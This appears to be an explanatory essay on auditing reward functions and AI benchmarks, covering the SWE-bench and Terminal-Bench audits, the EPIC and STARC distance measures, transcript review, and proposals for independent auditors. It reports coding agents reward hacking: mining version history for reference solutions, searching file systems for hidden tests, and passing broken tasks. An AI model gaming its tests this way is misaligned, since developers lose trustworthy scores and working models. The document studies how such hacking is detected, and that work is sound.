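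A laboratory that pays for human judgment may therefore unknowingly base its reward on another model's judgment, which it could have had for far less by prompting a judge model itself. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and otherwise often chose at random. Random choices add noise, while deliberately bad ones train the reward model to favor the opposite of what people want.

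The episode is mixed evidence about automation. Some contractors thought a model could do their job well enough to get paid, but OpenAI's suppliers still think human judgment is worth paying for and protecting. Cox's sources rated chatbot answers and didn't build environments, and their accounts don't show how common the practice is. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees raised the same worry about people who do build environments, asking, "how do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

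### The precedent of the prompt engineer

In 2023, many people expected "prompt engineer", a specialist in wording instructions for language models, to become a major profession. *From Prompt Engineer to AI Product Owner* (Past the Bots, November 2026), a post on a careers site, still listed it among the jobs that involve putting AI to use, alongside AI consultant, AI operations manager and data annotator. The listing is little evidence of how many people hold the job.

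Prompting skill has spread into other jobs. Barber and Denain's interviewees want it in people who write training tasks, and Anthropic prefers software engineers who have built "prompt pipelines". Its fellowship requires philosophers and lawyers to have hands-on experience with Claude. Models have also become better at understanding loosely worded requests, so ordinary users need a specialist less.

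Reward writing could follow the same path, but it is harder for amateurs to pick up because mistakes take longer to notice. A bad prompt usually produces a bad answer within seconds, and the writer can try again, whereas a bad reward may produce rising scores for weeks and reveal its fault only after training, in a model that many people use. Companies therefore have more reason to pay for expertise in rewards than they had for expertise in prompts, especially for the few rewards that shape a widely used model. A claims manager whose rubric affects one company's agent may need only a good tool and a colleague's second opinion.

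## Auditing reward functions

In a reward audit, someone other than the author checks a reward function or training environment for errors. An audit can range from a colleague's second opinion on a rubric to a team of engineers reviewing hundreds of tasks. Auditors look for two kinds of error. A verifier may accept work that fails the intended objective, which allows reward hacking. It may also reject work that meets the objective, which penalises honest attempts and, as *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* showed, makes agents more likely to hack.

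### Reading the verifier

The simplest method is to compare what the instruction requires with what the verifier checks. An auditor who did this for the median task might notice that no test checks whether the user's list stays in order.

The best-documented example is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

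In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task asked for a diagram tool to use Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features outside the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

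The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and faulty problems are likely to be in that group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4 percent.

When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faults of this kind, but they missed these. Checking that a test accepts a given solution is much easier than imagining every correct solution it might reject.

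An overly strict test also favours agents that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Using such a test as a training reward would favour remembering the original programmers' choices over solving the problem.

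### Comparing the reward with an alternative

An auditor may also have a second reward for the same task, such as an earlier version or one that another designer wrote independently. Comparing the raw numbers can mislead, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing which policy is best. Reward-distance measures remove such differences first. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, transforms both rewards so that any shaping cancels out, and then computes

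$$D(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the transformed rewards over a chosen sample of behaviour. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The median task has a single score at the end, so it has no shaping to remove. Suppose the user cares only about correct medians. The four submissions described earlier got rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1 but deserved 1, 0, 0 and 1, because the third used stored answers. The correlation between the actual and deserved rewards is 0.58, and the EPIC distance is 0.46. Now suppose the auditor samples 100 submissions, of which 50 are correct, 49 are plainly wrong and one uses stored answers. The correlation rises to 0.98 and the distance falls to 0.10, even though the tests are the same, because exploits make up a smaller share of the sample. Training could make the exploit common, so a small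 EPIC distance is reassuring only for a mix of behaviour like the sample's.

Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of measures called STARC in 2023 that gives a stronger guarantee. In a simple form, the distance is

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $c$ removes differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies, and the division puts both rewards on the same scale. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose under one reward by switching to a policy that the other ranks at least as high. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss even for policies nobody has sampled. But calculating it requires knowing how the environment responds to each action, which is realistic for a small simulated world but not for a coding agent with a command line.

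An auditor cannot use either measure to determine which of the two rewards is right. If two designers both forget to penalise pressing too hard on a patient's arm, their rewards may have a distance of zero.

### Searching for exploits

An auditor can ask a strong model to look for exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. Frontier models given only the task description could hack 323 of the tasks, or 16 percent. In a hacker-fixer loop, one agent attacks the verifier and another repairs it.

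A successful attack gives the auditor a working exploit to inspect, so it is strong evidence that the verifier is flawed. Failing to find an exploit is much weaker evidence that the verifier is sound, because a weak agent can run many times without finding an exploit that a stronger one almost always finds, as in the earlier toy example. Auditors therefore have to repeat the search when stronger models appear. They also need to check repairs, since a test strict enough to block an exploit may also reject legitimate solutions.

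Even a careful review process can miss many defects. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, the creators of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an agent try to cheat on every one. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and a judge model and still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks.

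### Reading transcripts of high-scoring runs

Some hacks become obvious only when someone looks at what the agent did. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at Poolside, a company that develops coding models, that gained 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. The score of about 64 percent would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. The agent had found the reference solutions in the projects' version history. After the team removed the history, they read samples of the agent's work and found several more layers of hacking.

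Reading transcripts is slow, and a small sample will often miss a rare hack. If one in 200 high-scoring runs is a hack, an auditor who reads 50 of those runs has a 22 percent chance of seeing one. Reading 500 raises the chance to 92 percent. Auditors therefore use models to read them, as Cursor did to find copied bug fixes.

Models that check runs for reward hacking miss some hacks and flag some honest runs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks, and the model catches 90 of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest runs. People then have 288 flagged runs to check, 198 of which are honest. Checking these runs removes the false alarms but can't recover the ten hacks the model missed. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges this limit in its review of agents' transcripts. People confirmed every case of cheating NIST reported, but its tool may have missed others.

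Transcripts also show failed attempts to cheat, which don't affect the score. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them. Some searched the version history, then the version-control system's data files, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. Gui argues that models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but tests of finished models can't show where the behavior came from.

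### Rescoring the work

Finally, the auditor can run held-out tests on work that earned a high reward. These tests expose stored answers, but they miss faults that nobody thought to test for. They also can't expose a copied bug fix, because the copy is correct.

The value of held-out tests depends on the task. On the short problems in *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues found that a judge model was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Held-out tests helped far more on the much larger programs in *SpecBench*.

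*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in its tasks. Because the designer knows exactly what each exploit looks like, a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on human reviewers or judge models. This is a good way to measure an agent's tendency to hack, but it can't find the flaws that designers left in a reward by accident.

### What auditors found in newer benchmarks and training environments

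After its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately.

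The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers' review found 249. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little and therefore pass incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the other 445.

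An agent that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent in Cursor's open-access test, so it must have passed more than half of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too easy to pass, but others are hard to pass without already knowing the answer.

Correcting Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed (a correlation of 0.958). A benchmark can therefore still be used to rank models when many of its tasks are faulty. Errors matter more in a training reward because the agent learns from each task. Buchanan and colleagues counted the tokens in failed attempts at the corrected tasks and found that 28.8 percent had gone into work that the corrected version showed was solvable. In training, such attempts might have earned no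 reward for honest work.

Version 4.0 of the Terminal-Bench benchmark fixed 19 tasks after users reported faults or the project's own leaderboard runs revealed them. The project also adopted version numbers that distinguish changes to the agent's environment, which require running the agents again, from changes to the verifier, which only require regrading their saved work. Errors in a training reward are harder to correct because the agent has already learned from them by the time developers find them, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

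Training environments are usually private, but the Chinese company Xiaomi published those for its MiMo v2.6 model. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) found that two-thirds of them leaked information through their version history. This doesn't mean that the model cheated on two-thirds of its tasks, since it may not have used the leaks, but Poolside's agent and Cursor's results show that agents do use them. Such leaks are among the easiest faults to find and repair, so their presence in so many environments suggests that nobody had checked the environments thoroughly.

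### Who does the auditing

AI developers audit the benchmarks they report and the rewards they train on. They have the best access because they can see the private environments and every transcript. They also have reasons to overlook faults that raise their scores, though OpenAI and Poolside both published findings that cast doubt on high scores.

Benchmark maintainers rely partly on outsiders to report problems, but they can also demand evidence from the companies they rank. After several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that developers must submit transcripts of every passing attempt and that a hacked attempt would score zero. Independent evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as NIST have less to gain from a high score, but they mostly examine finished models and can't normally inspect the rewards used to train them.

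Start-ups have begun to offer audits as well. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* grew out of an audit of ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Vetto found so many problems that it designed its own process and released 50 new tasks. It has also audited Terminal-Bench 4, which CMLKevin and Sun cite as an example of how exploitable such tasks are. A company that audits tasks and also builds them has an incentive to find faults in other people's work, so its findings are most convincing when it publishes the exploits.

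In November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, proposed placing auditors inside Chinese laboratories. Their team would work with each laboratory's safety staff to find and repair faulty environments bought from domestic suppliers. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They also say, based on conversations with employees, that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and are unwilling to accept delays.

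The proposal would solve the problem of access and give laboratories free or cheap help with a fault that wastes their computing budget. Independence is harder to secure, because embedded auditors need a laboratory's permission to stay, and CMLKevin and Sun also plan to publish regular reports on the failures they see. A laboratory may welcome reports about its suppliers more than reports about itself. The staffing figure is a rough estimate from people seeking funding and partners, and the post describes a plan without reporting any results.

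### Documentation and legal requirements

An audit is easier if the designer has recorded what the reward was meant to do. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues, proposed a standard document for this in 2022. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, describe its six parts:

1. the system and where it will operate
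2. what it is meant to optimise, and why machine learning is a suitable way to do so
3. how it may affect different groups of people
4. the technical implementation
5. the evaluation
6. plans for maintenance

The report also includes a log of changes. The designers are supposed to update the report after deployment because some effects of a reward appear only then. For example, if a news recommender earns reward for clicks, editors may start writing more sensational headlines. The tests described above wouldn't reveal this, because the reward and the agent might both still work as they did during the audit even though the news had changed.

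Lambert and colleagues prepared sample reports for a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical policy for merging traffic. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, such a report would have listed both the aim (a short commute) and the reward (average speed), so an auditor could have questioned the difference before a larger network exploited it. The log could also have helped with the goblins if it had recorded which models' answers OpenAI reused as training data. But a report is useful only if its author notices what matters, and the people who wrote a faulty reward may repeat their assumptions when they describe it.

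No law or standard appears to require an independent review of training rewards. The closest is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document their main training choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, with exemptions for some open models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe any use of outside evaluators. A developer could comply with both laws without showing any of its training environments to outsiders. CMLKevin and Sun hope to help draft standards for safety during training.

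### Whether auditing will remain human work longer than writing

Models already do much of the work in an audit, and their share has grown quickly.

| Audit | What models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Attempted the problems and probed other models for memorised answers | Reviewed all 138 problems, at least six engineers to each |
| SWE-bench Pro | Filtered 731 tasks to 286 and investigated those | Made the final decisions and reviewed the 286 tasks, five engineers to each |
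| ProgramBench Vetted | Judged, repaired and attacked the tasks | Chose the programs, settled unclear cases and approved the results |

In Vetto's process, people also turn recurring faults into criteria for the models that judge later tasks, so people have fewer similar decisions to make later. OpenAI says flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to detect because better models can inspect the prompts, tests and transcripts.

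The size of modern training sets is another reason to automate audits. *SCALECUA* generated more than 27,000 tasks. If a filter flagged 39 percent of them, as in SWE-bench Pro, and five engineers each spent an hour on every flagged task, the review would take about 26 person-years. Developers are unlikely to pay for that, so people will review samples and leave the rest to models.

The best argument for keeping people involved in audits is that a model auditor may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the reward. Suppose a model writes 1,000 rewards, 100 of them faulty. An unrelated auditor that catches 80 percent of the faults leaves 20. A copy of the model that wrote the rewards, making the same assumptions, might catch only 20 percent and leave 80. Running the copy more often won't help much if it makes the same mistake every time.

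OpenAI's comparison gives this argument some support. The engineers reported inadequate tests, which let an agent earn a reward for incomplete work, more than twice as often as the agents' review did. Finding these faults requires noticing what is missing, which models also did poorly in *RubricBench*. But nobody knows which of OpenAI's two counts is more accurate, and people share blind spots too, since three experts approved each of the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. A developer could also get a different point of view from another company's model, since a group of models caught more of the errors planted in research papers than the best single model did.

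An audit's independence depends on who controls it and who gains from the result, so the need for independence is a weaker reason to employ people as auditors than it first seems. A supplier that checks its own environments is not independent, whether it uses its own model or its own staff. An outside organisation could run an independent audit with very few people.

People will probably keep approving audits after they have stopped writing most reward functions. Somebody has to decide whether a disputed test is fair, whether a remaining fault is acceptable and whether to stop a training run that has already cost millions of dollars. A model can advise on these decisions, but a company, regulator or court will want a person or an organisation to answer for them. Writing a reward function involves fewer such decisions once the objective is settled.

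Approval could take very little labour, however. In accounting, software can check far more transactions than a person could, but US securities law guarantees work for accountants by requiring listed companies to have an independent accountant audit their accounts. Reward auditors have no such legal guarantee, so demand for them depends on whether developers believe an outside check saves more in wasted training and embarrassing failures than it costs.
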